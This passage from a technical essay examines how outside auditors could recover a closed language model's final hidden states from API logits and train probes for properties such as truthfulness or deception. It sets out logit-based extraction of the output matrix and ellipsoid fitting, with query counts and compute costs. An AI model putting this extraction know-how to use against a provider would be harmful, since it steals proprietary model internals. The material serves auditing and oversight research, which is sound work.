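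A small neural network used as a probe falls between the two groups. Its first layer is linear and can absorb G, so an equivalent network always exists, but training may not find it. Kornblith and colleagues note that gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and G changes those directions.

Some published findings about truthfulness depend on the geometry that G distorts. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) defines a "truth vector" as a model's hidden state before it completes a prompt truthfully minus its state before a false completion. The paper compares this vector with and without relevant background in the prompt, reporting the angle between the two versions and the ratio of their squared lengths. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, background made the vector longer on average in seven of eight datasets, with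 a ratio of 1.18 on one set of geographical fact-checks. In the worked example, G⁻¹ turns two vectors of equal length into vectors with squared lengths of 4 and 2, so a true ratio of 1 becomes 2. An outsider who computed 1.18 from recovered states therefore couldn't tell whether the true vector had grown or shrunk.

### Whitening

Whitening gives insider and outsider a measure of length that both can calculate. Choose a fixed collection of prompts, and let μ and K now be the mean and covariance of g over the whole collection. The whitened state is

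u = K^(−1/2)(g − μ)

and its covariance over the collection is the identity matrix. The outsider does the same with the recovered states, whose mean is μ̂ = G⁻¹μ and whose covariance is K̂ = G⁻¹K(G⁻¹)ᵀ:

û = K̂^(−1/2)(ĝ − μ̂) = Ru, where R = K̂^(−1/2)G⁻¹K^(1/2)

To see what kind of matrix R is, multiply it by its transpose:

RRᵀ = K̂^(−1/2) [G⁻¹K(G⁻¹)ᵀ] K̂^(−1/2) = K̂^(−1/2) K̂ K̂^(−1/2) = I

R is therefore a rotation. Kornblith and colleagues prove an equivalent statement with a different matrix factorization.

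Rotations preserve lengths, so the weights Rw on û have the same L2 penalty as the weights w on u, and they give the same scores. With the same labels and penalty strength, insider and outsider therefore get the same probe, even with fewer than h labels. Their probes also match under early stopping because rotating a linear model's inputs doesn't change how gradient descent proceeds, as Kornblith and colleagues note. A difference-of-means probe also becomes consistent between them. If the whitening uses the labelled prompts themselves, that probe's direction is the one linear discriminant analysis would give.

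The whitening prompts don't need labels, but there must be more than h of them, or K has no inverse. An outsider who recovered W already has such a collection. The recovered states of the reference prompts are the columns of Vᵀ, whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1, so the singular value decomposition has already whitened them apart from a shift of the mean and a common factor of √n.

An outsider who simply adds an L2 penalty in these coordinates is thus penalising something meaningful. With G = HV, the squared length of the outsider's weights works out as

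‖Gᵀw‖² = wᵀHHᵀw = Σᵢ (w·gᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the reference prompts. The insider's ordinary penalty limits the size of the weights, whereas the outsider's limits the size of the scores. This matters when a property lies in a direction along which g barely varies. The insider needs large weights to read it and pays heavily for them, but the outsider doesn't.

The insider's and outsider's probes are equivalent after whitening only if both whiten. The insider could instead train an ordinary penalised probe without whitening, which might be better. Kornblith and colleagues argue that the relative scale of directions carries information, because image networks trained from different random starts have similar leading principal components. Whitening discards that information. It also magnifies errors in the weakest directions, such as the eleven that GPT-2 Small loses to rounding. Dropping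 weak directions first would help, but the insider and outsider would have to drop the same ones. Their choices could differ because the insider ranks directions by how much g varies and the outsider by how much the logits vary.

Kornblith and colleagues recommend a similarity measure that keeps relative scale, but their evidence for the value of scale in transformers is mixed. They trained ten identical translation encoders and used several similarity measures to match each sublayer with its counterpart in the other encoders. Canonical correlation, which is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, found the right match 85 to 95% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer they read the states. The linear version of their recommended measure found it 74 to 96% of the time. Scale evidently isn't essential for matching layers, although that task is easier than detecting a lie.

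Rescaling each coordinate separately, as Long and colleagues did, does not generally reduce the unknown transformation to a rotation. Suppose the two entries of g in the worked example are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The entries of ĝ are 2g₁ + g₂ and g₂, with variances of 5 and 1 and a covariance of 1. After rescaling, both have variance 1, but their correlation is still 1/√5, or about 0.45. If ĝ were a rotation of g, its entries would be uncorrelated. An outsider who copies the usual preprocessing from an open-model study and then adds a penalty will therefore get a different probe from the insider's.

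The output matrix W provides another shared measure of length without extra prompts. Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product" under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that they defined it on the rows of W, and that their concrete version depends on how those rows vary across the vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this inner product to place tokens and contexts in one set of coordinates.

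An outsider can calculate this inner product because G cancels. For two hidden states, it equals the dot product of their centred logit vectors, divided by l, so the outsider and the provider get the same cosine similarity from those vectors. But this cosine measures how similar the predictions are, so a difference in g that barely changes the logits will barely change it.

### Could the distortion be worse than linear?

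The outsider's method produces a linear distortion by construction. Identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's outputs determine its internals, shows that under a fairly mild condition, no other recovery method can distort the hidden states nonlinearly and still reproduce every probability. This matters because a linear probe couldn't undo a nonlinear distortion.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two models that both compute softmax(Wg) and always give the same probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits depends only on their probabilities, so it must be the same in both models:

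(w_a − w_b)·g = (w′_a − w′_b)·g′

where w_a and w_b are rows of the first model's output matrix and the primes mark the second model. Choose h pairs of tokens and stack the differences into matrices L and L′, which gives Lg = L′g′. If both matrices are invertible, g′ = (L′)⁻¹Lg. The same matrix works for every prompt, so one model's hidden states are a linear transformation of the other's.

Roeder and colleagues require that such token pairs exist and call this the diversity condition. Essentially the same condition let Nazir and colleagues use log-probability differences as a recovered state. The proof holds wherever the second model came from, whether it is the outsider's factorization of the logits or a separate network trained until it imitated the closed model perfectly.

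In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have different widths. They prove that equal probabilities guarantee a linear relation only between the parts of the hidden states that affect the probabilities. The remaining parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. The probe equivalence therefore doesn't cover directions of g that the centred output matrix ignores, which an insider can probe but an outside auditor can't.

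Marconato and colleagues also prove that linear probing, as they define it, works either in all models with the same probabilities or in none. The result applies when the directions involved lie in the part of the hidden state that affects the probabilities. Their unusual definition concerns questions such as "Is the text written in English?" A linear classifier on the hidden state of the text alone must reproduce exactly the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if the question came after the text. An auditor's probe only needs to agree with outside labels most of the time, and the calculation with v = Gᵀw covers that case without the theorem.

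These theorems require exactly equal probabilities. Two separately trained models never quite satisfy this, and Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that models of limited width may not be able to represent the true distribution of text. An outsider who studies a single closed model is in a better position, because the true and recovered states describe the same model and only noise and missing scores break the equality.

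### What G forbids, and how anchors can fix it

Because G is unknown, an outsider cannot import an existing probe. A probe trained on an open model is a list of weights for that model's coordinates, and nothing links those coordinates to the recovered ones. Even a leaked probe trained on the closed model itself would be useless on ĝ, because the outsider would have w but need Gᵀw. The same applies to a dictionary of sparse-autoencoder features. An audit therefore has to start by training new probes on states recovered from the closed model.

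How much work this takes depends on the property. For a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, the auditor can reuse an existing labelled dataset and only has to collect the closed model's scores. If the property is one of the model's behaviour, such as whether it answered deceptively, the auditor has to label the closed model's own answers.

There is an exception when the auditor knows something in both coordinate systems. Such an anchor can determine G. The most plausible case is a company that fine-tunes an open model (trains it further on its own data) and sells access to the result. If fine-tuning hardly changed the output matrix, the open model's matrix W₀ is a good approximation to W. The outsider has Ŵ = WG from the logits and can solve W₀G ≈ Ŵ by least squares:

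G ≈ (W₀ᵀW₀)⁻¹W₀ᵀŴ

With log-probabilities, both matrices must be centred first. The true state is then approximately Gĝ, in the open model's coordinates. The calculation is h separate least-squares problems, each with l equations and h unknowns. Carlini and colleagues used the same alignment to check their results, with the true W in place of W₀. Their small errors show that it works well when the known matrix is the right one.

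If fine-tuning changed W₀ to W₀ + E, the estimated state is off by (W₀ᵀW₀)⁻¹W₀ᵀEg. The residual of the fit can help detect such a change. A random E would lie almost entirely outside the column space of W₀, because h is much smaller than l. For a model with the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b, only about one part in 70 of E's squared size would fall inside. A substantial change would therefore leave a visible residual, so a tiny residual is good evidence that the output matrix barely changed. The exception is E = W₀S for some matrix S, which leaves no residual, but ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce exactly that.

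Once G is known, the auditor can apply probes and feature dictionaries trained on the open model's final hidden state. These may no longer work, because fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, and the direction that marked deception in the open model may represent something else in the fine-tuned one. The auditor would still need labelled prompts from the closed model to test the probe, but far fewer than they would need to train it.

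An auditor can also use known hidden states as anchors. If the auditor knows g for h prompts and these states are linearly independent, the h pairs of g and ĝ determine G. This would apply if a company kept an open model's layers and replaced only its output matrix. Carlini and colleagues cite a very similar case, in which Zanella-Beguelin and colleagues extracted a private final layer on top of a public encoder.

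A looser anchor uses an unrelated open model. The auditor could run the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fit a linear map from the closed model's recovered states to the open model's final hidden states, and then apply the open model's probe. This approach has some experimental support. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more closely related by linear transformations than three earlier layers were. In smaller experiments on images, this similarity grew with the amount of training data and the size of the networks. But the GPT-2 models belong to one family, so the result may not hold for unrelated models, and a strong average correlation doesn't mean that the map will preserve the particular direction a probe needs.

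This approach is also riskier for some properties than for others. Both models read the same text, so a map fitted on shared prompts will mostly carry information about that text, which may be enough to detect whether a statement is true. But if the closed model has learned to deceive in situations where the open model is honest, the open model's states contain no sign of the deception, and training a map to predict those states does not reward preserving it.

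## What the final normalization adds and removes

The final normalization gives every prompt's last internal vector the same length. An outsider can in principle use this to narrow the unknown transformation G from any invertible matrix to a rotation, which would make the angles and distances between recovered states correct. But the normalization also discards the vector's original length, so a probe on the final hidden state can't detect a property that only that length encodes.

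### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

RMSNorm, as described earlier, turns the last internal vector x into x̂ = x / √(ε + mean(x²)). The other usual normalization, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average entry from every entry:

x̂ = (x − mean(x)) / √(ε + var(x))

The mean and variance are taken over the h entries of x. Apart from the tiny effect of ε, x̂ has length √h for every prompt, so all the normalized vectors lie on a sphere. With LayerNorm, their entries also sum to zero, which restricts them to a slice of that sphere with one fewer dimension.

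If Γ is the diagonal matrix of learned gains and β is the learned offset (zero in models without one), the final hidden state is g = Γx̂ + β and the logits are

z = Wg = (WΓ)x̂ + Wβ

The gain merges with the output matrix, and an outsider can't separate the two. The offset adds the same vector, Wβ, to the logits at every step, and a probe's own offset can absorb it. Carlini and colleagues found in 2024 that no open model with RMSNorm used offsets, so Wβ is zero for those models.

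A linear map stretches a sphere into an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse. The logits therefore lie on an ellipsoid centred on Wβ, inside the h-dimensional subspace that W spans, rather than filling that subspace.

The recovered states lie on an ellipsoid too. It is simplest to leave out the offset, count WΓ as the output matrix and count x̂ as the hidden state, so that x̂ = Gĝ. Because x̂ has squared length h, every recovered state satisfies

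ĝᵀAĝ = h, where A = GᵀG

An outsider who finds A can factor it as A = MᵀM. Any such M equals OG for some rotation O, so Mĝ = Ox̂. This is the true normalized state rotated by an unknown O that is the same for every prompt.

For example, take h = 2 and again let G⁻¹ have rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Suppose three prompts have the normalized states (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1.4, 0.2), each with a squared length of 2. The outsider recovers (3, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0.2). An ellipse centred on the origin has the equation ap² + bpq + cq² = 2, and substituting the three recovered points gives a = 0.25, b = −0.5 and c = 1.25. A therefore has rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 1.25).

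One valid M, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1), returns the true states. Another, with rows (0, −1) and (0.5, −0.5), returns (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (−0.2, 1.4), which are the true states rotated by 90 degrees. The outsider can't tell which M is right, but both correctly make the first two states perpendicular. In the recovered states, the first two were about 63 degrees apart before M was applied.

### Fitting the ellipsoid

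Carlini and colleagues describe a procedure that also handles an offset:

1. Collect the logit vectors and subtract the first one from all of them, so that the ellipsoid passes through the origin. Use the singular value decomposition to reduce each vector from l entries to h.
2. Every reduced vector y now satisfies yᵀAy − 2dᵀy = 0 for an unknown symmetric matrix A and an unknown vector d. This equation is quadratic in y but linear in the entries of A and d, so ordinary linear algebra can solve for them, up to a common factor.
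3. Compute the centre, c = A⁻¹d, and scale A so that cᵀAc = 1.
4. Factor A as MᵀM. The vector M(y − c) is the normalized state up to a rotation and a fixed factor of √h.

A has h(h + 1)/2 distinct entries and d has h. The procedure needs one logit vector for each of these entries, plus the one that step 1 subtracts from the rest, for a total of h(h + 1)/2 + h + 1. That is 2,145 for a width of 64 and about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. Solving for the entries takes time up to the order of h⁶. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method on Pythia-14M, a very small open model, but they consider it prohibitive for large production models.

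Finlayson and colleagues extended this work in 2025 to identify which model produced an output. An ellipsoid can serve as a model's signature, because a vector of log-probabilities that lies on a model's ellipsoid almost certainly came from that model. They tested this on outputs from open models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. The true source's ellipsoid was always the nearest to the output by several orders of magnitude, even when one of the alternatives was an earlier checkpoint of the same model. They also tried to recover an ellipsoid from outputs alone, to find out how easily someone could forge a signature.

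Carlini and colleagues' fitting step sometimes failed on small models, because ε leaves the states slightly inside the sphere and the best-fitting quadratic surface may then not be an ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues switched to an algorithm that considers only ellipsoids. On their test model, which had 1 million parameters and a width of 64, it closely recovered the centre, orientation and amount of stretch, though it consistently underestimated the stretch slightly. Using more outputs improved the fit, with diminishing returns.

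They then estimated the cost for larger models, using OpenAI's prices from September 2025 and fitting times that they extrapolated from widths of 8 to 256 on 64 processors.

| Model | Width | Vectors needed | Query cost | Fitting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 | 4 years |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 | not given |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 16,167 years |

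Finlayson and colleagues warn that the times are only meant to give an intuition. They tried to speed up the fit, but it needs more memory than graphics processors have, and approximate methods ruined the accuracy. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) point out that the computation required is large but still polynomial, so better algorithms or bigger computers could reduce the obstacle.

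The estimate of thousands of years may be too high for someone with a supercomputer. For a width of 4,096, the linear system in step 2 has about 8.4 million equations and as many unknowns. Solving it directly takes roughly 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and about 560 terabytes of memory. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second could in principle finish in minutes. Solving the system is therefore possible, but it takes the resources of a national laboratory rather than those of a small audit team.

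The number of vectors is harder to reduce, because with fewer vectors, many different ellipsoids fit the data equally well. At 4,096 scores per vector, 8.4 million vectors require about 34 billion scores, about 1,700 times as many as the auditor needs for 5,000 training prompts. The auditor needs far fewer prompts than vectors, since each generated token has its own hidden state. About 42,000 replies of 200 tokens would be enough if the API returned all the necessary scores at every step.

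### Noise

Precision could be a bigger obstacle than computing time. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) measured the effect of noise on a toy model of width 64. Khilar says the paper explains a known attack rather than introducing a new one, but its controlled setting separates two kinds of error.

Khilar added random noise to logits with a typical size of 1, raising the noise in steps from 0.0001 to 1. The singular values gave the correct width every time. A drop between the 64th and 65th singular values marks the width. The ratio between these two values fell from about 25,000 to 2.6 as the noise increased, so the drop was still present when the noise was as large as the logits. The error in W, after the best rotation, grew in proportion to the noise, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.6 × 10⁻².

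A correct width is therefore no evidence that the recovered states are accurate. An auditor who found a sharp drop at 4,096 might still have a poor estimate of W, and errors in W carry over to every ĝ. The toy may also be an easier case than a real model. GPT-2 Small, for example, has directions so weak that rounding alone hides them, and Khilar reproduced that effect by restricting the toy's states to fewer dimensions than its width.

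Fitting the ellipsoid is more sensitive to such errors than fitting a linear probe. Its equations contain squares and products of the recovered entries, and the unknown matrix A has millions of entries, compared with a few thousand weights in a probe. Nobody has shown that logits in a 16-bit format are precise enough to fit an ellipsoid at a width of several thousand.

### Why a rotation always remains

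Even a perfect fit leaves the rotation O unknown, and collecting more logits would not help. Carlini and colleagues prove this by constructing a second model that gives the same outputs but has different hidden states.

Start with the original model and any rotation O. Multiply by O everything that enters the residual stream, meaning the token vectors at the bottom and the update from each block. The residual stream is now Ox wherever it used to be x. A rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number as before and returns Ox̂. Then merge each gain into the weights that follow it, and multiply those weights on the right by Oᵀ. Because OᵀO is the identity matrix, every block receives the input it would have received in the original model. At the output layer,

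(WΓOᵀ)(Ox̂) = WΓx̂

so the logits are also the same for every prompt. The proof allows for ε, which only changes how the division depends on length. With LayerNorm, O must also keep the vector of all ones on its own line, so that subtracting the mean still works, but this rules out very few rotations.

No statistic of the logits can distinguish the two models, so an outsider with only logits can recover W only up to a rotation. The ellipsoid fit roughly halves the number of unknowns in G, from h² to h(h − 1)/2. Khilar confirmed the result numerically. After the fit, a rotation was enough to align the recovered W with the true one to within rounding error, and that rotation was about as far from the identity as a random one.

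An outsider who knows something else about the weights might still determine O. Carlini and colleagues suggest exploiting the fact that many providers store weights in 4 or 8 bits, which limits each weight to a few values. Almost any rotation of such a matrix would give entries between the allowed values, so in principle only the right orientation fits. But finding it is an integer problem that is NP-hard in general, and similar problems form the basis of some cryptography. Carlini and colleagues note that particular cases could still be easy.

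The output matrix may be a poor target for this idea. According to Finlayson and colleagues, providers generally don't quantize it. A 16-bit matrix also has a limited set of allowed values, but they are close together. Neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0001 apart near 0.02, a typical size for a weight. Carlini and colleagues' smallest errors in W, measured with the true matrix as a guide, were 3 to 8 × 10⁻⁵, about half that spacing. The outsider also recovers WΓ rather than W, and the entries of WΓ are allowed values multiplied by unknown gains.

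### What the ellipsoid would give an auditor

The ellipsoid adds little for a linear probe. Whitening already lets an insider and an outsider train the same penalized probe, and it takes slightly more than h prompts, while the ellipsoid takes about h²/2. Unlike whitening, the ellipsoid also restores the distances and angles between the normalized states.

Knowing the ellipsoid helps principal component analysis most, since whitening removes the principal components. An outsider who knew it would find the same variances as an insider, and the same score for each prompt on each component, apart from an arbitrary sign. An auditor could then look for the main ways in which a closed model's states differ without labelling any prompts. The outsider's nearest neighbours and clusters would also match the insider's, and so would penalized probes that the insider trained without whitening. An outsider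 could also meaningfully compare lengths, as Adarsh and colleagues did with truth vectors.

This geometry applies to x̂, the vector before the gain. An insider who works with g has a version in which the gain has scaled each coordinate, so the two sides must remove the gain before comparing angles.

A rotation still mixes all the coordinates, so single entries remain meaningless, and probes and feature dictionaries from elsewhere remain useless. At a width of 4,096, a direction imported without correcting for the unknown rotation would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with the correct one. But the outsider could find the insider's features in rotated form by training a sparse autoencoder from scratch.

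A cooperative provider could make all of this easy. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that requires companies to give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party, which could then settle disputes about whether a model produced a harmful output. The third party could also compute any hidden state up to a rotation once it had enough scores, without having to fit the ellipsoid itself. It could check each recovered state too, because a vector assembled from the scores of two different hidden states would usually lie off the ellipsoid.

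### What the normalization erases

RMSNorm gives the same result for x and 2x. In a model of width 2, the internal vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13), so every later step treats them identically. If x were shorter for uncertain answers, an insider could detect this by measuring its length. Even an insider's probe on g would miss this signal, because g is computed after the normalization removes the length.

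Normalization loses less information about properties that depend on direction. An insider's probe on x gives the score w·x + b. If b is zero, normalization divides the score by a positive number, so the probe's yes-or-no decision stays the same. That number varies between prompts, however, so the ranking of prompts can change, and so can the AUROC. If b isn't zero, reproducing the decision from x̂ requires a threshold that varies with the length of x, but a linear probe on x̂ has a fixed threshold.

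LayerNorm also removes the mean of x. Adding the same number to every entry of x leaves x̂ unchanged, so a probe can't read anything stored in the mean. The learned offset partly hides this loss by moving the normalized states off the plane through the origin. The logits therefore still span h dimensions, although they vary in only h − 1.

Carlini and colleagues used this to test which type of normalization a model has. Subtracting the average logit vector from every output removes the constant Wβ, and if the model uses LayerNorm, the hth singular value then drops. They saw the drop in open models known to use LayerNorm and in OpenAI's ada and babbage, but not in Gopher-7B, which uses RMSNorm with offsets. An auditor of a LayerNorm model has to remove the direction with no variance before whitening, because otherwise the covariance matrix has no inverse.

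The constant ε preserves a trace of the length, since a longer x ends up slightly closer to the full radius. Finlayson and colleagues found that the normalized lengths for Llama 3 8B all fell within about 0.0015% of the maximum. Rounding to BF16 is hundreds of times coarser than that, so the trace is useless in practice.

### Does length matter to a probe?

For several common properties, the length of a hidden state seems to carry almost no information that a probe could use. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. For each model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the raw hidden states, another on the same states scaled to length 1, and a third on the length alone. The probes on scaled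 states did about as well as those on raw states, while the probes on length stayed near chance. The lengths also varied least, relative to their average, after the last block, so the final normalization has less variation to remove than it would earlier in the model.

Other work on hallucinations normalizes the states on purpose. The linear probe in *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) takes the residual stream after LayerNorm as input, and *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) normalizes the vectors from every layer to make their scales comparable. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) applies the final normalization and output layer to the vectors from intermediate layers, and the resulting confidence scores still help predict whether an answer is correct.

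Some evidence suggests that a vector's length matters inside the model. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed either the length or the direction of vectors in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, which uses LayerNorm, moving them the same distance in both cases. They tested whether the model preferred sentences in which the verb agreed with its subject. With a displacement of 5, about 20 to 30% of a typical vector's length, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 69.1% when they changed the length, but only to 87.9% when they changed the direction. However, changing the direction did far more damage to next-word prediction in general, up to 43 times as much at the smallest displacement. Models with RMSNorm showed a different pattern.

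These results don't conflict, because Vardhan and Teja measured what the model's output depends on rather than what a probe can read. The length of a middle-layer vector can affect the output even though each block normalizes its input. Later blocks add their updates to the vector, and an update of a given size changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. By the last layer, the difference in length has partly become a difference in direction, which remains after the final normalization.

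Apart from the trace that ε leaves, the length of the very last vector can't affect anything the model does, because the output layer receives only the normalized version and later tokens attend to vectors from before the end of the last layer. An insider might still find a property recorded in that length, as a by-product of earlier computation, that an outsider would miss. Aparin and Gaintseva's results make this unlikely for truthfulness, but they didn't test deception. Anyone with an open model could test for it by training the same three probes on the vectors just before the final normalization.

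## Whether recovered states reveal more than the logits

An auditor calculates recovered states from logits, so the states can't contain information that the logits lack. An auditor with a full set of exact logits could train a probe on them directly. Recovery still makes the probe easier to train when the logits are noisy. It is more useful when an interface displays only a few scores, because a full recovered state then contains much more information than those scores.

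### Why a probe on ĝ is also a probe on the logits

The least-squares formula gives ĝ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀz, where M = WG. A probe with weights v on the recovered state therefore computes

v·ĝ + b = a·z + b, where a = M(MᵀM)⁻¹v

A linear probe on the recovered state ĝ computes a weighted sum of logits. Since the logits are z = Mĝ, a probe with weights a on the logits also gives the same scores as a probe with weights Mᵀa on ĝ. The two kinds of probe can therefore detect the same things. This result is derived and assumes exact logits for the whole vocabulary.

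In the toy model with four tokens, the new prompt had logits of 2, 1, 3 and 1 and a recovered state of (1.5, 0.5). A probe with weights (1, −1) on that state gives a score of 1. The formula turns these weights into (0, 1/3, 1/3, −1/3) on the logits, which also gives 1. The weights (0, 1, 0, 0), which select the second logit, give 1 as well. In this model the third logit is always the sum of the first two, so adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1, 0) to the logit weights never changes a score. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the logit weights can change in 95,904 independent ways without changing any score.

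If a linear probe's weights on the log-probabilities don't sum to zero, its score includes log Σ exp(z_j), the constant subtracted from every logit. This constant is a nonlinear function of g, so a linear probe on ĝ misses it, but the auditor can supply it by appending the mean log-probability to ĝ.

A linear probe on ĝ also misses confidence. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens whose logits differ by d. It is equally confident at d = 5 and d = −5 and undecided at d = 0, but a weighted sum can't be high at both ends and low in the middle. Detectors that work from outside the model often rely on measures of confidence. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) looks for hallucinations using a logistic regression whose inputs include the mean and maximum entropy of the top-scoring tokens, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. An auditor with recovered states should add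 these features, since they can be computed from the logits already collected.

Nazir and colleagues compared compressed log-probabilities with the whole probability vector, which indirectly tests the equivalence because the two inputs should be equally informative at a single generation step. Compression helped their network reconstruct prompts on Llama 2 Chat, but the advantage disappeared on unfamiliar prompts.

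| Target model and test set | Compressed | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, coding prompts | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat, assistant conversations | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 base, coding prompts | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama 2 base, assistant conversations | 4.1% | 6.3% |

The figures are the shares of prompts each method recovered exactly, and the differences are small relative to their standard errors. Nazir and colleagues suggest that compression sometimes helps because the compressed vector is a linear function of the hidden state, which may make the information easier for the network to use.

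### Fitting 4,096 weights or 100,000

With exact logits, the larger number is misleading, because only 4,096 independent combinations of the weights make any difference.

Noise changes this. Rounding gives each of the 100,000 logits its own small error, so the logit vectors vary slightly in every dimension. The additional 95,904 dimensions contain only error, but a probe can use them to memorize its training prompts.

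| | Recovered state | All logits, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including the offset | 4,097 | 100,001 |
| Prompts needed before random labels stop being perfectly separable | about 8,200 | about 200,000 |
| Storage for 5,000 prompts, at 4 bytes per number | 82 MB | 2 GB |
| Typical length of the error vector, in logit units | 2.3 | 11.4 |

With 20,000 labelled prompts, a probe on the noisy logits can still fit random labels perfectly, but a probe on ĝ can't. The last row assumes that the errors are independent and come from rounding to the nearest 0.125, as BF16 does for large logits. The typical error is then 0.125/√12, or about 0.036, and the length of the error vector grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Projecting the logits onto the subspace of W removes about 96% of the squared error, and it keeps all of the signal if the auditor knows that subspace accurately.

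Recovery can therefore reduce the number of labels an auditor needs. The auditor can find the 4,096 useful dimensions just by querying the model with unlabelled prompts. Without recovery, the probe has to be trained to separate signal from noise using labelled prompts, which someone may have to judge by hand.

But an L2 penalty can have much of the same effect. Suppose an auditor has far fewer than 95,904 training prompts. The error vectors of different prompts are then nearly perpendicular, and the part of each that lies outside the subspace of W has a squared length of 95,904 × 0.036², or about 125. The errors therefore add about 125 to each prompt's dot product with itself and very little to its dot products with other prompts. An L2 penalty of strength 125 changes least squares in the same way. A probe that fits the noisy logits with the shortest possible weight vector will make roughly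 the same predictions as a penalized probe on clean logits, although the auditor hasn't chosen the strength of the penalty.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) tests a similar choice on real hidden states. It runs an answer through an open "observer" model, which need not be the model that wrote the answer, and probes the observer's states for signs of hallucination. Reducing those states to 512 principal components left 513 parameters to fit and added nothing once the probe was trained. Keeping all the dimensions and tuning the penalty worked slightly better. The benefit of recovery may therefore be mostly convenience for a well-tuned probe on complete logits, though this experiment used hidden states rather than noisy logits.

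Recovery also lets the auditor calculate unseen scores from about h known ones, which no penalty can do. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of words that signal compliance and refusal. This measure agreed with hidden-state refusal directions in 10 of 12 tests, but it needs scores that a standard top-k display often omits.

### What a few hundred logits contain

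Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple measured how much linear probes can learn from different numbers of logits. They used three open models that accept images: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B. Most of their tests used 2,400 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten simple objects in up to eight colours. They asked the models questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word" and saved the hidden states and logits for the first token of the reply. They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the object in the question (the target) and of the other objects. All questions about an image went into the same split, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorizing images.

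For a probe on k logits, they chose the k tokens that reached the highest logits anywhere in the training set and used the same tokens for every question. They set k to multiples of L, the number of layers (33 to 41). They also simulated an API that displays 20 scores by keeping each question's 20 highest logits and replacing the rest with the lowest of those 20, the highest value a hidden logit could have had.

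The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were as follows.

| Input to the probe | Target colour | Target size | Target position | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 2 logits ("yes" and "no") | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.78 |
| L logits | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| 2L logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
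| 15L logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 15L logits, only 20 visible | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 1.55 |

The first three columns of results show accuracy, and the last shows the average error in the count. Position means one of nine squares in a grid.

Some of the colour accuracy comes from the question rather than the image, because many questions name the target's colour. But the probes also predicted properties that the question didn't mention, though somewhat less accurately. Results were similar for the other models. For LLaVA-7B, colour accuracy was 0.81 from the best hidden layer, 0.78 from L logits and at most 0.56 when 20 logits were visible. For Llama-3.2-11B, the figures were 0.78, 0.60 and 0.36, and the probe needed 2L logits to reach 0.75.

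The logits also retained information about parts of the image that the question didn't ask about. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B ordinary photographs, asked it about an object other than a person, and trained probes to tell whether the photo included a person. Accuracy was 0.94 from the best hidden layer, 0.92 from 13L logits, and 0.58 when only 20 logits were visible. Guessing would give 0.50.

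At 15L, the probe had about 500 to 600 logits, roughly an eighth of the number needed to recover the hidden state of a model with a width of 4,096. It still predicted colour as well as a probe on the hidden layer. Either the colour information is spread across many directions of the hidden state, or the output vectors of the chosen tokens happen to point in useful directions. Either way, an auditor interested only in colour would gain nothing from recovering the other directions.

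The result for the count of other objects is less clear. Accuracy was still improving at 15L, so more logits might have closed the gap with the hidden layer. But the best hidden layer usually came before the last one, so some of its information may never have reached the logits. Training probes on all the logits, or on a recovered state, would have shown how much of the gap came from each cause.

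In tests on two properties, the probes beat chance after training on as few as 100 queries, even with only 20 visible scores, and their performance levelled off at around 5,000 queries. However, all the answers were single words, and colours and objects in an image may be much easier to detect than a model's dishonesty. The experiment shows what an outsider could learn from the logits of open models, but it didn't involve a closed model or recovering W.

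### When the interface shows only 20 scores

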